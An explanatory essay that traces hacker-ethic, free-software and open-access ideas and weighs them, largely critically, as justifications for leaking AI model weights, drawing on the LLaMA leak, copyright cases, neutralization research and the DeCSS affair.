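# Open-source and information-freedom ideology as a motive for leaking AI models

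## The hacker ethic and the claim that information wants to be free

Information-freedom ideology is the belief that useful information should be free to copy, and that anyone who restricts it should have to justify doing so. It took shape among American programmers from the late 1950s onward. Since 2023, both leakers and onlookers have invoked it to explain or applaud leaks of AI models.

Leaking an AI model usually means leaking a file of its weights, the billions of numbers that a program adjusts during training until the model's outputs are good. The code that runs the weights is short by comparison and often already public. Training a large model can cost many millions of dollars, but copying its weights costs about as much as copying any other large file. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model, train it further or remove its safeguards, and the developer has no control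 over what they do with it.

A weights leak makes a model's weights file public without the consent of whoever controls it, and nobody can recall the file once strangers have downloaded it. An access leak is more limited. It lets the public use a model that still runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can switch the access off and no outsider ends up holding the weights. In an open-weight release, the developer chooses to publish the weights, usually under a licence that sets conditions. The released file could be identical to a leaked one. The two events differ in consent, and the traditions that people cite in defence of leaking disagree about how much consent matters.

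### Levy's six tenets

The journalist Steven Levy gave the ideology its best-known wording in *Hackers, Heroes of the Computer Revolution* (1984). The book describes a dozen or so young programmers, many from the Tech Model Railroad Club, who gathered around the TX-0, an early computer at MIT, in the late 1950s. They called themselves hackers, which meant obsessive tinkerers more than people who broke into things. From their habits Levy drew a "Hacker Ethic" of six tenets.

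The first tenet is that access to computers, and to anything else that might teach you how the world works, "should be unlimited and total." Levy illustrates this with the club's Midnight Requisitioning Committee. When the railroad needed diodes or relays, a few members waited until dark and took them from wherever MIT kept such parts. They were otherwise scrupulously honest, but none of them seemed to regard this as stealing, which Levy calls "a willful blindness."

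The next principle, "All information should be free," reflected how the hackers shared software. The TX-0 came with almost none, so they wrote their own tools and left them in a drawer beside the console for anyone to use. Nobody had to write the same routine twice, and anyone could improve the best version. The argument is practical, that sharing produces better programs, though Levy adds that some hackers held the belief unconditionally. The book presents both the drawer and the midnight raids as expressions of one ethic, but the difference that matters for leaks is that the programmers put their own work in the drawer, while the diodes taken in the raids belonged to somebody else.

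"Mistrust Authority – Promote Decentralization" was a reaction to how IBM's machines were run at MIT. They stood behind ropes, and users had to hand their punch cards to official operators, whom Levy calls "priests." By contrast, almost anyone could walk up to the TX-0. The remaining tenets have less to do with secrecy. One is that hackers should judge one another by their hacking and ignore degrees, age, race and position, so a twelve-year-old named Peter Deutsch was welcome at the console. Another is that you can create art and beauty on a computer. For example, the group competed to shorten a routine for printing decimal numbers until one member pinned up a version only 46 instructions long. The last is that computers can change your life for the better.

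Scholars still use the list. Coleman (2012), in *Phreaks, Hackers, and Trolls*, treats it as shorthand for a mix of aesthetic and pragmatic commitments, including information freedom. But it is an outsider's reconstruction. Levy himself says that the TX-0 group issued no manifestos and that its precepts were "silently agreed upon." Many of the subjects he met in November 1984, at a conference his book had inspired, did not recognise themselves in it.

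The publisher and writer Stewart Brand had instigated the event, which drew about 125 hackers, and the following May he printed a lightly edited transcript of one morning's discussion. In that transcript, Brand (1985), *How the Information Economy Is Being Created and Shaped*, the programmer Mark Miller says he resented the book's attempt to "shoehorn in" the idea that hackers as a group opposed intellectual property. He had always thought intellectual property was a good idea. Robert Woodhead, who co-wrote the game *Wizardry*, gave his programming tools to anybody but would let no one touch the finished game: "that's my soul in that product." Bill Atkinson of Apple would have loved to tell people about graphics algorithms he had found, but he kept quiet because he did not want IBM to have them. But Brian Harvey, formerly of MIT, argued against owning software at all. He said his own version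 of the Logo language was about 90 percent his work, but it rested on another programmer's structure, years of research at MIT and elsewhere, and tools that still other people had written.

Levy replied to Miller that Steve Russell's *Spacewar*, a game written at MIT in 1961, improved because Russell left the code where others could work on it. Levy also pointed out that only about fifty of the computers that could run it were ever made, so Russell gave up no money by sharing it. The hackers' generosity was real, but they grew used to sharing when they had very little to lose by it.

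### What Brand said

The phrase "information wants to be free" comes from the same morning. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had been complaining about companies that cancel a product and then refuse to let the engineer who built it take it elsewhere. "That's a hiding of information, and that is wrong," he said. Brand replied that he saw a paradox. Information, he said, "wants to be expensive, because it's so valuable," and having the right information where you need it can change your life. But it also "wants to be free," because distributing it keeps getting cheaper. Brand said the two tendencies were in conflict.

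The "wants" in "information wants to be free" is a figure of speech for economic pressure. One pressure comes from the information's value to the person who receives it, which may be high, and the other from the cost of making another copy, which falls towards zero in a digital medium. A seller can charge what the information is worth only while controlling the copies, and every improvement in copying makes that control harder to keep. A model's weights file fits this pattern closely because it is very expensive to produce, valuable to many people, and trivial to duplicate.

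The solution Brand praised that morning was shareware, and he did not conclude that people should take what they liked. Bob Wallace, who was in the room, gave away his word processor PC-WRITE, encouraged users to copy it for their friends, and asked those who kept it to register for $75. He expected to gross about $225,000 that year. Wozniak responded to the paradox by saying, "Information should be free but your time should not."

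Brand kept refining the point for several years. His own account of the phrase, Long Now's *The history of "information wants to be free"*, gives the version from his 1987 book *The Media Lab*, which includes both halves of the claim, that information wants to be free and that it wants to be expensive. He predicts there that the tension "will not go away," because each round of new devices makes it worse. In later talks, including one at a computer security conference, he warned that people who cling to the expensive half miss everything happening in the free half.

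The public kept only the free half. Brand notes that by 1997 a writer in *Wired* was calling it the single dominant ethic of the digital community. Siklos (2009), in *information wants to be free and expensive*, complained that hardly a day passed in media and technology circles without somebody crying the slogan to justify copying another person's content. Brand himself, asked around that time whether too much was being given away, professed "a pretty profound faith in the market" to find ways of charging for things that people value, in Big Think's *What Does Information Really Want?*

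The short form of the slogan combines Levy's moral claim that information *should* be free with Brand's observation that falling costs are making information hard to contain. Someone who leaks a file because "information wants to be free" draws on Levy for moral permission and on Brand for the sense that the leak was inevitable. The low cost of copying explains why a leak is easy and hard to reverse, but it doesn't show that the leak was right.

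### Free software

Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory who also spoke at the 1984 conference, developed the moral position most fully. In the early 1980s he saw a community that shared its programs give way to companies that sold software under secrecy agreements. In *The GNU Manifesto*, Stallman (1985) wrote that the Golden Rule required him to share any program he liked with other people who liked it, and that he could not in good conscience sign a nondisclosure agreement or a software licence. So he resigned from MIT and began writing GNU, a complete operating system that anyone could copy.

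The movement demands freedom for the user, whatever the software's price; Stallman sold early copies of one GNU program on tape for $150. *GNU & The Free Software Foundation* (Stallman, 2004) lists four freedoms that a program must give its users to count as free software. They may run it however they like, study and change its source code (the human-readable text that programmers write), give copies to others, and publish their modified versions.

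Stallman refused to put the program in the public domain, although that was the obvious way to grant all these freedoms. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* explains that a company could improve public-domain code and sell the new version without releasing the source, leaving its buyers with none of the freedoms the author intended. Copyleft prevents this. The author claims copyright in the program, then attaches a licence, typically the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work provided that they pass it on under the same terms. A company that ships a closed version has broken the terms and has no other permission to copy the code, so the author can enforce the copyright against it. The GNU Project says that abandoning the copyright "would make copyleft impossible."

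Free software therefore depends on authors choosing to release their programs. It also depends on copyright, which lets other authors refuse but also binds anyone who redistributes a free program to keep it free. The movement's need for copyright became clear in 2009, when Sweden's Pirate Party proposed cutting commercial copyright to five years. Stallman, in *How the Swedish Pirate Party Platform Backfires on Free Software*, supported weaker copyright in general but objected to this plan. After five years, makers of closed software could use GPL code in their products, but free-software developers would get nothing in exchange because the closed programs' source would still be secret. He suggested that companies deposit their source code with a third party, who would release it when the five years ran out. The two sides eventually converged. *Stallman Endorses Pirate Party Position on Trademarks,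 Patent and Copyright Monopolies* (2012) reported his support for a revised platform that would require owners to register their works if they wanted a longer term, up to 20 years.

### Open source, open access and warez

Open-source development uses many of the same licences and much of the same code as free software, but leaves out the moral claim. A later preface to Stallman's manifesto, hostile to the newcomers, says that people who disagreed with the free-software movement's ethical values coined the term "open source" in 1998 to promote "an amoral approach to the same field." A more sympathetic account of the open-source case is the argument Levy made about *Spacewar*, that code tends to improve when many people can read and repair it. On that view, a company that keeps its source closed may be making a mistake, but it wrongs nobody. Publication requires the developer's consent, and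 the developer picks the licence. Open-weight releases of AI models owe more to this tradition than to any other.

The founding statement of the open access movement, which came out of a meeting in Budapest in December 2001, calls for anyone to be able to read, download and redistribute research articles online without paying. The Budapest Open Access Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2002) requires "author consent, not just user need or desire," and disclaims any wish to open up copyrighted work against the holder's will or to change copyright law. This condition hardly hinders the campaign, because scholars earn no royalties on journal articles and mostly want readers. The initiative does not cover software, or works such as textbooks whose authors hope for income. The programmer and activist Aaron Swartz later pursued the same goal without requiring consent.

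The "Warez Scene" is an underground network of groups that compete to release films, games and software before the official sale date, without the owners' consent. Eve (2021) argues in *Warez* that members are motivated by prestige rather than a belief in free information. Groups race to be first with a release, couriers move files between private servers for places on weekly scoreboards, and each release carries a text file, often decorated, that credits the people who cracked it. Members do not demand that information be free to everyone. In an extract reprinted in punctum books' *Out Now*, Eve describes the Scene as being "about seeking credit" and notes that members object in many of its documents to outsiders learning about it at all.

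Eve limits the argument to this elite layer and allows that people on public file-sharing sites may just want free films. He also concedes that Scene members benefit materially because they never need to buy what they trade. Still, his account shows why it is hard to infer motives from a leak, since a person can put a valuable file online without permission, take no money for it, and be interested mainly in competing for status. Les Earnest, a former head of Stanford's AI laboratory, had made a similar point about hacking in general at the 1984 conference, saying that for most people it was "primarily" an ego trip.

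### The case for leaking, and Stallman's answer to it

Of the four traditions, free software gives a would-be leaker the most support. Stallman's manifesto calls restricting a program "deliberate destruction" because it leaves humanity poorer than it needs to be. It treats intellectual property as a set of licences that society grants for its own benefit and may reconsider when they do harm. In his 2004 talk, Stallman adds that it is unethical even to promise secrecy about "generally useful technical information, such as software." Anyone who accepts these claims and thinks a model's weights are information of this sort will find it hard to object to publishing them, because on this view the developer had no right to restrict them and the promise to keep them secret was itself wrong.

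Stallman comes closest to the leaker's situation in a dilemma he describes in the same talk. A friend asks you for a copy of a program whose licence forbids sharing. You can break the licence, or you can keep to it and be a bad neighbour. Stallman says that breaking it is the lesser evil, because the person you wrong deserves it for trying to divide you from other people. The audience applauded. But he still considers it an evil, because "it's not good to live your life by lying to people," and he says the right course is to foresee the dilemma and refuse the program. In his essay *Why Software Should Not Have Owners*, he similarly writes that "Cooperation is more important than copyright," but immediately adds that underground cooperation "does not make for a good society."

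How far this covers a leak of weights depends on how the leaker got them. An engineer who signed a secrecy agreement in good faith and later came to think it wrong is in roughly the position Stallman describes, though giving one copy to a friend who asks is very different from publishing the weights to the whole world. Someone who signs the agreement intending to break it has told the kind of lie Stallman objects to. The example doesn't cover a thief who breaks into the developer's servers. The duty the movement asserts falls on authors. The GNU Project's *Why Software Should Be Free* concludes that programmers should encourage others to share and improve "the software we write."

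The movement's working rules also discourage the use of leaked code. The GNU Project tells contributors never to consult the source code of Unix, the commercial system that GNU set out to replace, or of any other proprietary program. The rule appears under legal issues, so it is better evidence of caution than of principle, but it makes leaked source code useless to the best-known free-software project. A leaker also cannot turn stolen code into free software by attaching the GPL to it, because only the copyright holder can grant that licence.

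Stallman responded to proprietary programs by writing replacements and giving them away, so that people could share software and, in the manifesto's phrase, "obey the law." Few of his admirers have been as strict about the law. Stallman recalls that John Perry Barlow, a well-known campaigner for freedom online, once asked members of an audience to raise a hand if they had no unauthorised copies of software. Only Stallman raised his, which surprised Barlow until he recognised him.

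## How the ideology presents a leak as a public good

Anyone who uses information-freedom ideology to defend leaking an AI model has to fill in some steps. Set out in order, they run roughly like this:

1. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing and takes nothing from the company that holds them.
2. Keeping people out therefore wastes value, because they could have used the model at nobody's expense.
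3. The company has a weak claim to keep people out, because it built the model from other people's work.
4. Nobody can undo a release, so one person acting once is enough.
5. The harm is likely to be small.
6. So leaking the weights is permissible, and may even be a duty.

This argument is a reconstruction, and a person can accept some of its steps and reject others. Several of them appear in a note that Shawn Presser, a research scientist, posted on the code-sharing site GitHub in March 2023 under the username shawwn. Presser was offering a faster way to download the recently leaked weights of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. His note shows the reasoning of a sympathetic copier, not that of the leaker.

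### What economists mean by a public good

In ordinary speech a public good is anything that benefits the public, but economists use the term more narrowly. Paul Samuelson's 1954 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, covers goods that everyone can enjoy in common because one person's consumption leads to "no subtractions from any other individual's consumption." Economists now call this non-rivalry. Rice is rivalrous because only one person can eat a given grain, but many people can enjoy the same symphony.

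A few years later Richard Musgrave added the test of excludability, which is whether anyone can stop people from using the good. A landowner can fence a field, but someone who pays for a streetlight cannot keep the neighbours from seeing by it. Most economists now reserve "public good" for goods that are both non-rivalrous and non-excludable, such as national defence. They call a good that is non-rivalrous but excludable, such as a film at a cinema that charges for entry, a club good.

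A model's weights are non-rivalrous, since one person's use of them doesn't leave less for anyone else. While the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, the model is close to a club good, because the developer can exclude people who don't pay. A leak of the weights ends that ability to exclude, which makes the model a public good in the technical sense.

A leak only partly removes a developer's ability to exclude people, because excludability depends on law as well as technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a fence rarely stops a determined trespasser, and that land counts as excludable mainly because courts will enforce the owner's right to keep people off. After a leak, a developer can do little about a hobbyist with a copy at home, but it may still be able to deter a business. Presser warned his readers that LLaMA came with a non-commercial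 licence, and that anyone who built a paid service on it shouldn't be surprised if Facebook's lawyers "come knocking." Economists use the term "partial public good" for a good from which a supplier can exclude some people but not others, such as a parade that residents of tall buildings watch for free while people in the stands need tickets.

The chips that run a model remain rivalrous, since a processor handling one person's request cannot serve another's at the same time. This matters most for an access leak, which leaves the model on the developer's machines and so creates no public good in the economist's sense, or at most a very brief one.

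In economics, calling something a public good does not imply that it is beneficial. A good that nobody can be kept from using is also available to fraudsters, and according to the encyclopedia, people cannot opt out of a public good once it exists. Someone who argues that leaked weights are good for the public because they are non-rivalrous and non-excludable has switched from the economic meaning of the phrase to the everyday one. Whether the public benefits depends on what people do with the model.

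### What it costs to train a model and to copy it

LLaMA came in four sizes, from about 7 billion weights to 65 billion. Meta's paper *LLaMA* (2023) lists how many GPU-hours each took to train on Nvidia A100 chips, a GPU-hour being one graphics processor running for one hour. A user quoted in Presser's note was renting an A100 for $1.50 an hour. At that rate, training all four models would cost about $2.7 million.

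| Model | GPU-hours | Cost at $1.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 82,432 | $123,648 |
| LLaMA-13B | 135,168 | $202,752 |
| LLaMA-33B | 530,432 | $795,648 |
| LLaMA-65B | 1,022,362 | $1,533,543 |
| All four | 1,770,394 | $2,655,591 |

The files for all four models totaled about 235 gigabytes, and Presser downloaded them in 98 minutes. If sending data costs ten cents a gigabyte, a round number assumed here for simplicity, one copy costs about $23.50. Training cost about 113,000 times as much, so a thousand copies would cost less than 1 percent of the training bill.

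The true gap is wider, because the table counts only the final training runs. Meta's researchers estimate that developing the models used 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity, compared with 777 for those runs. Their formula assumes 400 watts per chip and adds a tenth for the data centre's overhead, so the larger figure corresponds to about 6 million GPU-hours, or $9 million at the same rate. Salaries would add to that. The rental rate is also probably too low for a linked cluster of 2,048 chips like the one Meta used.

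Copying a model costs almost nothing, but it may still take something from the holder. After the leak, Meta still had its file but could no longer decide who else could have it. For a company that sells access to a model, that control is most of what it has to sell. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, by the economist Arrow (1962), describes the same tension that Brand saw: without legal protection, any buyer can reproduce information and undercut the seller.

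A defender of leaking can reply that Meta was not selling LLaMA, so it had no sales to lose. The defender can also say of any developer that the money it fails to collect stays with its customers, so a leak transfers wealth without making society poorer. This second argument is correct for a model that already exists.

### Who pays for the next model

Suppose a developer charges $1,000 for a model that would be worth $100 to a student and costs about $24 to copy. The student goes without it, so $76 of potential value is lost and nobody benefits. Advocates of free information object to the total of such losses across everyone priced out. Secrecy also makes rivals repeat one another's work. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the successor to LLaMA, defends the model's open release partly on the ground that other companies will not have to pay for the same training, which took 3.3 million GPU-hours.

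Arrow accepted this reasoning but identified its main difficulty. He wrote that, from the standpoint of welfare, existing information should be available to anyone for no more than the cost of sending it. Free distribution "insures optimal utilization of the information but of course provides no incentive" to invest in research. In a market economy, a company pays for research by restricting access to the results, and the more it restricts them, the less everyone else can use them. In the case of an AI model, the restriction that prevents the student from using it also produces the revenue that paid for its development.

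An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about two people and a radio station, shows how free riding can prevent a good from being produced. In a version with two AI companies, each would gain 100 from having a model that costs 150 to train. If they split the cost, each ends up 25 ahead. If one pays alone and cannot keep the other from using the model, the payer loses 50 and the other gains 100. If neither pays, both get zero. Each company is better off not paying, whatever the other does, because 100 is more than 25 and zero is better than a loss of 50. So neither trains the model, though both would have preferred to share the cost. A developer that expects its weights to leak is in the position of the company that pays alone.

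How much one leak weakens this incentive depends on whether developers come to expect more leaks. Meta trained Llama 2 and gave it away within months of the LLaMA leak, so free copying did not stop the company from paying for another model. But Meta makes its money from advertising. A developer that depends on subscriptions might well spend less on training or give fewer outside researchers access to its weights.

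Arrow's paper also contains the best answer to the incentive problem. He argued that private companies would underinvest in research even with stronger property rights, because research is risky and they can capture only part of its value. He concluded that governments or other nonprofit bodies should finance much of it. A believer in free information can therefore accept Arrow's account of incentives and reply that the public should pay for models and then share them. This is a serious position, but it is an argument about who should fund training. A leaker takes a model that investors paid for expecting to control it, and does nothing to set up public funding.

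Two other points in the same paper partly support a leaker. Arrow shows that a monopolist has less reason to invent than a newcomer, because part of what the monopolist earns from an invention replaces profits it already had. A leak that lets competitors catch up might therefore push the leader to work harder. But the newcomer in Arrow's model collects a royalty from everyone who uses the invention, and after a leak there may be nobody to collect it from. Arrow also observes that information is the main raw material for further research, so restricting it slows down the work that others would build on it. This applies well to weights, which researchers can study and retrain. The argument for a leak is strongest where the model is useful for research and the developer was earning little from it.

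### Companies that copied without permission

Defenders of leaks often add that AI companies, unlike ordinary owners, cannot object when somebody copies their models, because they trained those models on other people's writing and pictures without asking. Elwes (2024), who took part in the artists' protest that opened OpenAI's Sora video model to the public that year, asked in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*: if artists' work isn't off limits to OpenAI, "why should their IP be off-limits for us?"

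The best-documented example is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It downloaded pirated books from two online collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and authors sued. According to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026), Judge William Alsup held that AI companies may train on lawfully bought books but did not extend this to pirated ones. The parties settled for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026.

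The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay about $3,000 a work, four times the legal minimum for ordinary infringement. It must also destroy the files it downloaded and any copies made from them. The deal covers more than 482,000 books. Authors give up claims only over Anthropic's copying up to August 2025 and can still sue over what its models produce. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) describes the settlement as the largest recovery ever in a copyright suit and says several appeals are pending.

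Anthropic copied whole books from pirate sites. The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the company used them to train Claude, but Anthropic has stated that no part of either collection was in the training data of any model it released commercially.

Meta has fared better in court, where a federal judge ruled in June 2025 that its use of thirteen authors' books to train Llama models was fair use, an exception to copyright. The lawyer Barry Sookman recounts that the authors might have won, or at least reached a jury, if they had shown that the models would dilute the market for their books, but they offered no meaningful evidence of this. Meta's researchers had described LLaMA's training data as publicly available, meaning that anyone could get it, whether or not the people who wrote it had agreed.

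The argument from reciprocity can be put as a dilemma. If copying without permission wrongs the owner, the company has wronged a great many authors and is badly placed to complain. If it does not, the leaker has not wronged the company. A developer can reply that training turns books into something new, whereas a leaker duplicates a file, and the judge in Meta's case did call training "highly transformative." But this defence covers only the training. The reciprocity argument therefore has the most force against a company that built up a library of pirated books, because that company also duplicated files.

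Even there, the argument only disqualifies the company from complaining. Other people can still object, including anyone who would be hurt by misuse of the model. The authors have the real grievance, and a leak would do little for them. In their suit against Anthropic, they won money and the destruction of the copied files. Publishing Claude's weights would bring them no money and would put whatever the model had learned from their books permanently beyond their control.

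The argument also sits awkwardly with the ideology it is meant to serve. If books should be free to copy, Anthropic did nothing wrong by copying them, and there is no wrong to repay. A believer can use reciprocity to catch a company out by its own standards, but cannot sincerely hold the copying against it. There is a version that avoids this, and it resembles what Brian Harvey said of his Logo program in 1984: the work rests so heavily on what others did that no single owner should control it. That gives the public a claim to some share in the model. It is harder to see how it gives one employee or tester the right to decide what the share is. (Whether copyright protects weights at all is a separate and unsettled matter.)

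### Permanence, harm and the right to decide

Presser stressed that LLaMA was already out. The torrent "isn't going anywhere," he wrote, and determined hackers could get the model whatever he thought about it. That is a fair defense for someone making a further copy, but it doesn't apply to the original leaker, who acted when the file was still private. Each person who adds a mirror can also say that one more copy makes no difference, but all the copies together are why nobody can take the model back.

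Because a leak is permanent, one act is enough to secure the benefit the leaker wants, but also the harm, with no chance of correcting a mistake. The risk of a mistaken leak grows with the number of people who have the file. Suppose a hundred people have access to a model that would be better kept private, and each has a 2 percent chance of wrongly deciding to release it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. The model can therefore get out even if nearly everyone judges correctly, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. The developer also decides alone and can be wrong to keep a useful model locked up, as a defender of leaking might point out, but it can reverse that decision by releasing the model later.

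Presser doubted that LLaMA would cause widespread harm, and he argued from precedent. People had called the largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, too dangerous to release, but four years later it had caused no widespread harm that he could see. He did write that letting anyone experiment with such models might become dangerous at some point in the next ten years. Asked whether he would want random people building nuclear weapons in their basements, he replied, "No, but we're not there yet." His argument was about one model in March 2023, and anyone who applies it to a much more capable model has to make the case again.

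Risk should be measured as marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. By that measure, the claim that a leak will do little harm is in tension with the claim that keeping people from using the model wastes a great deal of value. A leaked model that can do little that free models can't adds little risk but also little public benefit, while one far ahead of anything else adds a lot of both. Presser's note shows some of this tension, since he thought the public should have LLaMA but also that it probably fell short of OpenAI's models; the second-largest version didn't seem to know who Captain Picard was.

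One can reasonably answer that a leak's benefits and harms need not rise together. People who can already use an equally capable model through a paid service may still gain from having the weights, since they can study the model, adapt it and run it in private. But the same freedom also helps someone who wants to remove the model's safeguards.

The steps so far support the view that the developer ought to release the model, but they don't show that somebody else may release it without permission. A landlord may be wrong to keep a house empty during a housing shortage, but people will still disagree about whether a caretaker may hand out the keys. To justify the leak, a leaker has to believe either that good results outweigh broken promises or that a promise to keep useful information secret was never binding. Stallman came close to the second view, but he still objected to making such promises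 dishonestly. Calling the leak a duty is a stronger claim, because it means that a person with access does wrong by not leaking the model, even if leaking it would put their job or liberty at risk.

### The same reasoning as an excuse

Criminologists have studied similar arguments among juvenile delinquents. In *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957), Sykes and Matza noted that many delinquents felt guilty when caught, admired honest people, and thought some victims off limits. They therefore doubted a leading theory of the time, that delinquents belonged to a subculture with an inverted morality. They proposed that offenders accept the rules but stretch the exceptions. Most people think killing is wrong except in war or self-defence, and a delinquent adds a few exceptions of his own. He can do this before the act as well as after it, which lets him go ahead without thinking badly of himself.

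They described five ways of doing this and gave each a slogan. All five have a counterpart in the case for leaking.

| Technique | Slogan | Counterpart in a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | "I didn't mean it." | Information gets out sooner or later, whatever I do. |
| Denial of injury | "I didn't really hurt anybody." | The company still has its file, and the model is harmless. |
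| Denial of the victim | "They had it coming to them." | The company built the model on other people's work. |
| Condemnation of the condemners | "Everybody's picking on me." | The people calling this theft are pirates themselves. |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | "I didn't do it for myself." | Science and the public will benefit. |

The match is imperfect. Sykes and Matza were describing loyalty to a gang or a group of friends at the expense of society at large, while a leaker usually claims to be serving society. Denial of the victim fits better than the slogan suggests, because they noted that offenders also find it easier to forget a victim who is absent, unknown or "a vague abstraction," and a large technology company can be all three.

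No one seems to have tested the theory on people who leak AI models, but there is a fair amount of research on people who download films and music. For *Neutralizations and Rationalizations of Digital Piracy*, Moore and McMullan (2009) interviewed 44 American students who shared files. All knew it was illegal, and 42 said they would never shoplift a disc. When asked why they carried on, 25 mainly said that it hurt nobody, and seven mainly said that there was no real victim. Some said that file sharing helped musicians because fans would later buy the album. Yet very few of the students had bought many discs, and several could not remember the last time they bought one.

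Larger surveys have found a weaker connection. Ingram and Hinduja (2008), in *Neutralizing music piracy*, questioned 2,032 students and found that those who accepted the excuses pirated somewhat more music. Appeals to higher loyalties were more strongly linked to piracy among students who disapproved of unauthorised downloading, which fits the theory that such appeals quiet a bad conscience.

The survey that comes closest to measuring information-freedom ideology is Smallridge and Roberts's *Crime Specific Neutralizations* (2013). It added an item called "DRM defiance," the belief that piracy is acceptable as a protest against the software locks that publishers put on digital goods, or as a way around them. Among 304 students, this belief was the best predictor of willingness to pirate video games, and it was also associated with having recently pirated music and other media. Other results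 contradicted the theory. For example, students who condemned their condemners were less likely to have pirated anything. All of these findings are tentative because fewer than 9 percent of the students invited replied.

None of these surveys can easily show whether the reasons came before the copying or after it. For *Digital Piracy Through the Lens of Moral Intensity and Risk Perception* (2026), Kos Koklic, Kukar-Kinney and Vida surveyed 1,139 adults in the United States and Slovenia. Those who pirated more also justified it more, while those who thought piracy harmed society pirated less and justified it less. The researchers treat justification as following the act, but they call the order one of the field's main unsolved problems and add that an excuse for one offence can become the reason for the next.

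The neutralization approach does not separate excuses from sincere beliefs. A student who endorses DRM defiance may be looking for cover or may hold a considered view about software locks, and the survey scores both the same. Sykes and Matza were open about this, writing of one technique that it was "not the validity of this orientation that concerns us here, but its function." Later researchers have not always been so careful. In *A Model of Neutralization Techniques*, Kaptein and van Helvoort (2018) sorted 1,251 examples of excuses into four families and named one "distorting the facts," although a person who says that a leak did little harm may be right.

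A claim such as "this hurts nobody" can be a sincere argument or an excuse. It may be true or false in either case, but it is an excuse if the speaker would have gone ahead regardless. Sci-Hub is a website that gives away research papers without the publishers' consent. In a 2017 post on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, a critic of the site sorted the defences he had heard for it. One was that the site is illegal but not immoral, since some acts are wrong only because a law forbids them. Sykes and Matza had described delinquents drawing the same distinction sixty years earlier, when they explained denial of injury.

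People's actions are better evidence than their words. Someone who excuses an act must first think there is something wrong with it. Sykes and Matza set apart those who fully believe in the rightness of what they do, such as conscientious objectors and early Christian sects, and expected them to respond to punishment with indignation or a sense of martyrdom rather than guilt. Some people who copy without permission are like this. Rossello and Martinelli (2024) surveyed 2,849 academics in six European countries for *Breach of academic values and misconduct* and found that those who felt science had betrayed its core values were more likely to use Sci-Hub. This is a correlation, and downloading a paper is a much smaller step than leaking a model, but the finding suggests that a belief about how knowledge should circulate can move people to act.

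The same person can have more than one motive. Presser signed his note with his own name and staked his reputation on the download being safe, which suggests he saw nothing to be ashamed of. He thought it important for "individual hackers" to have the same tools as professional researchers. He also wrote that he had found the faster download because he was curious to try the biggest model and did not want to wait until the next day.

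## DeCSS and mass copying as protest

In 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he knew only online produced DeCSS, a small program that decrypted the films on DVDs. Film companies tried to remove it from the internet, and hundreds of websites put up copies, many of them in protest. Johansen had to explain in court, in both New York and Oslo, why he had helped make DeCSS, which few people who break copy protection ever have to do. The court records contain unusually good evidence about motive, including private chat logs from before anyone had sued.

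### What CSS locked

Hollywood studios began selling films on DVD in 1997. Digital copies do not degrade as videotape copies do, so the studios wanted copy protection before the release and adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS). The Oslo first instance court's *Jon Johansen Court Decision* (2003) describes CSS as using layers of keys. One key unlocks the film, a second unlocks the first, and a "play key" inside the DVD player unlocks the second. Each disc carries the second key in roughly 400 locked versions, one for each play key, so a player needs only one of them.

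Manufacturers obtained play keys from the DVD Copy Control Association for a modest fee, on condition that they keep the keys secret and build players that would show a film but not copy it. Developers of open-source software couldn't easily accept those terms, because anyone can read their source code, including any key written into it. In autumn 1999, Linux, the best-known open-source operating system, had no DVD player.

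Several people contributed to DeCSS. Someone calling himself "the nomad" reverse-engineered a software player from the company Xing, which had left its play key unprotected, and worked out how CSS decrypts a film. Another programmer, Derek Fawcus, had written code that let the disc drive and the player authenticate each other. Johansen combined the two and added a simple interface. The program ran on Windows and saved an unlocked copy of the film to the hard disk, where the user could play or copy it like any other file. Johansen, then 15, announced it on 6 October 1999 to Livid, an online group for people writing Linux software.

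The industry could still have disabled the program by leaving Xing's key off future discs. But the next day a stranger, Brian Demsky, wrote to Johansen that he was using the published code to guess the remaining keys, at 2.5 million guesses a second. CSS keys were only 40 bits long, so one home computer working at that rate could try all of the roughly 1.1 trillion possibilities in five days. By 9 October Demsky had about 400 keys, and revoking those would have made new discs unplayable on the machines people already owned.

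### The suit against 2600

The film industry sent letters demanding that websites remove DeCSS. Johansen complied, then put the program back the following weekend. In January 2000 eight studios sued Eric Corley, publisher of the magazine *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*. Corley had posted an article about the breaking of CSS, along with the program and links to other copies. *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the ruling of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, records his explanation that journalists have to show their evidence, and that leaving out the code would have been like "printing a story about a picture and not printing the picture."

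The studios relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law that forbids offering the public a tool designed mainly to break the locks on copyrighted works. The ban applies whether or not the person offering the tool wants to help pirates, though motive can matter for a few narrow exemptions. Judge Lewis Kaplan issued a preliminary injunction that month, and Corley took the program down. But he kept the links and urged readers to "take a stand and mirror these files." According to *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), Kaplan's decision for the U.S. District Court, S.D. New York, the defendants called this "electronic civil disobedience," and their list of links had grown to nearly five hundred by July.

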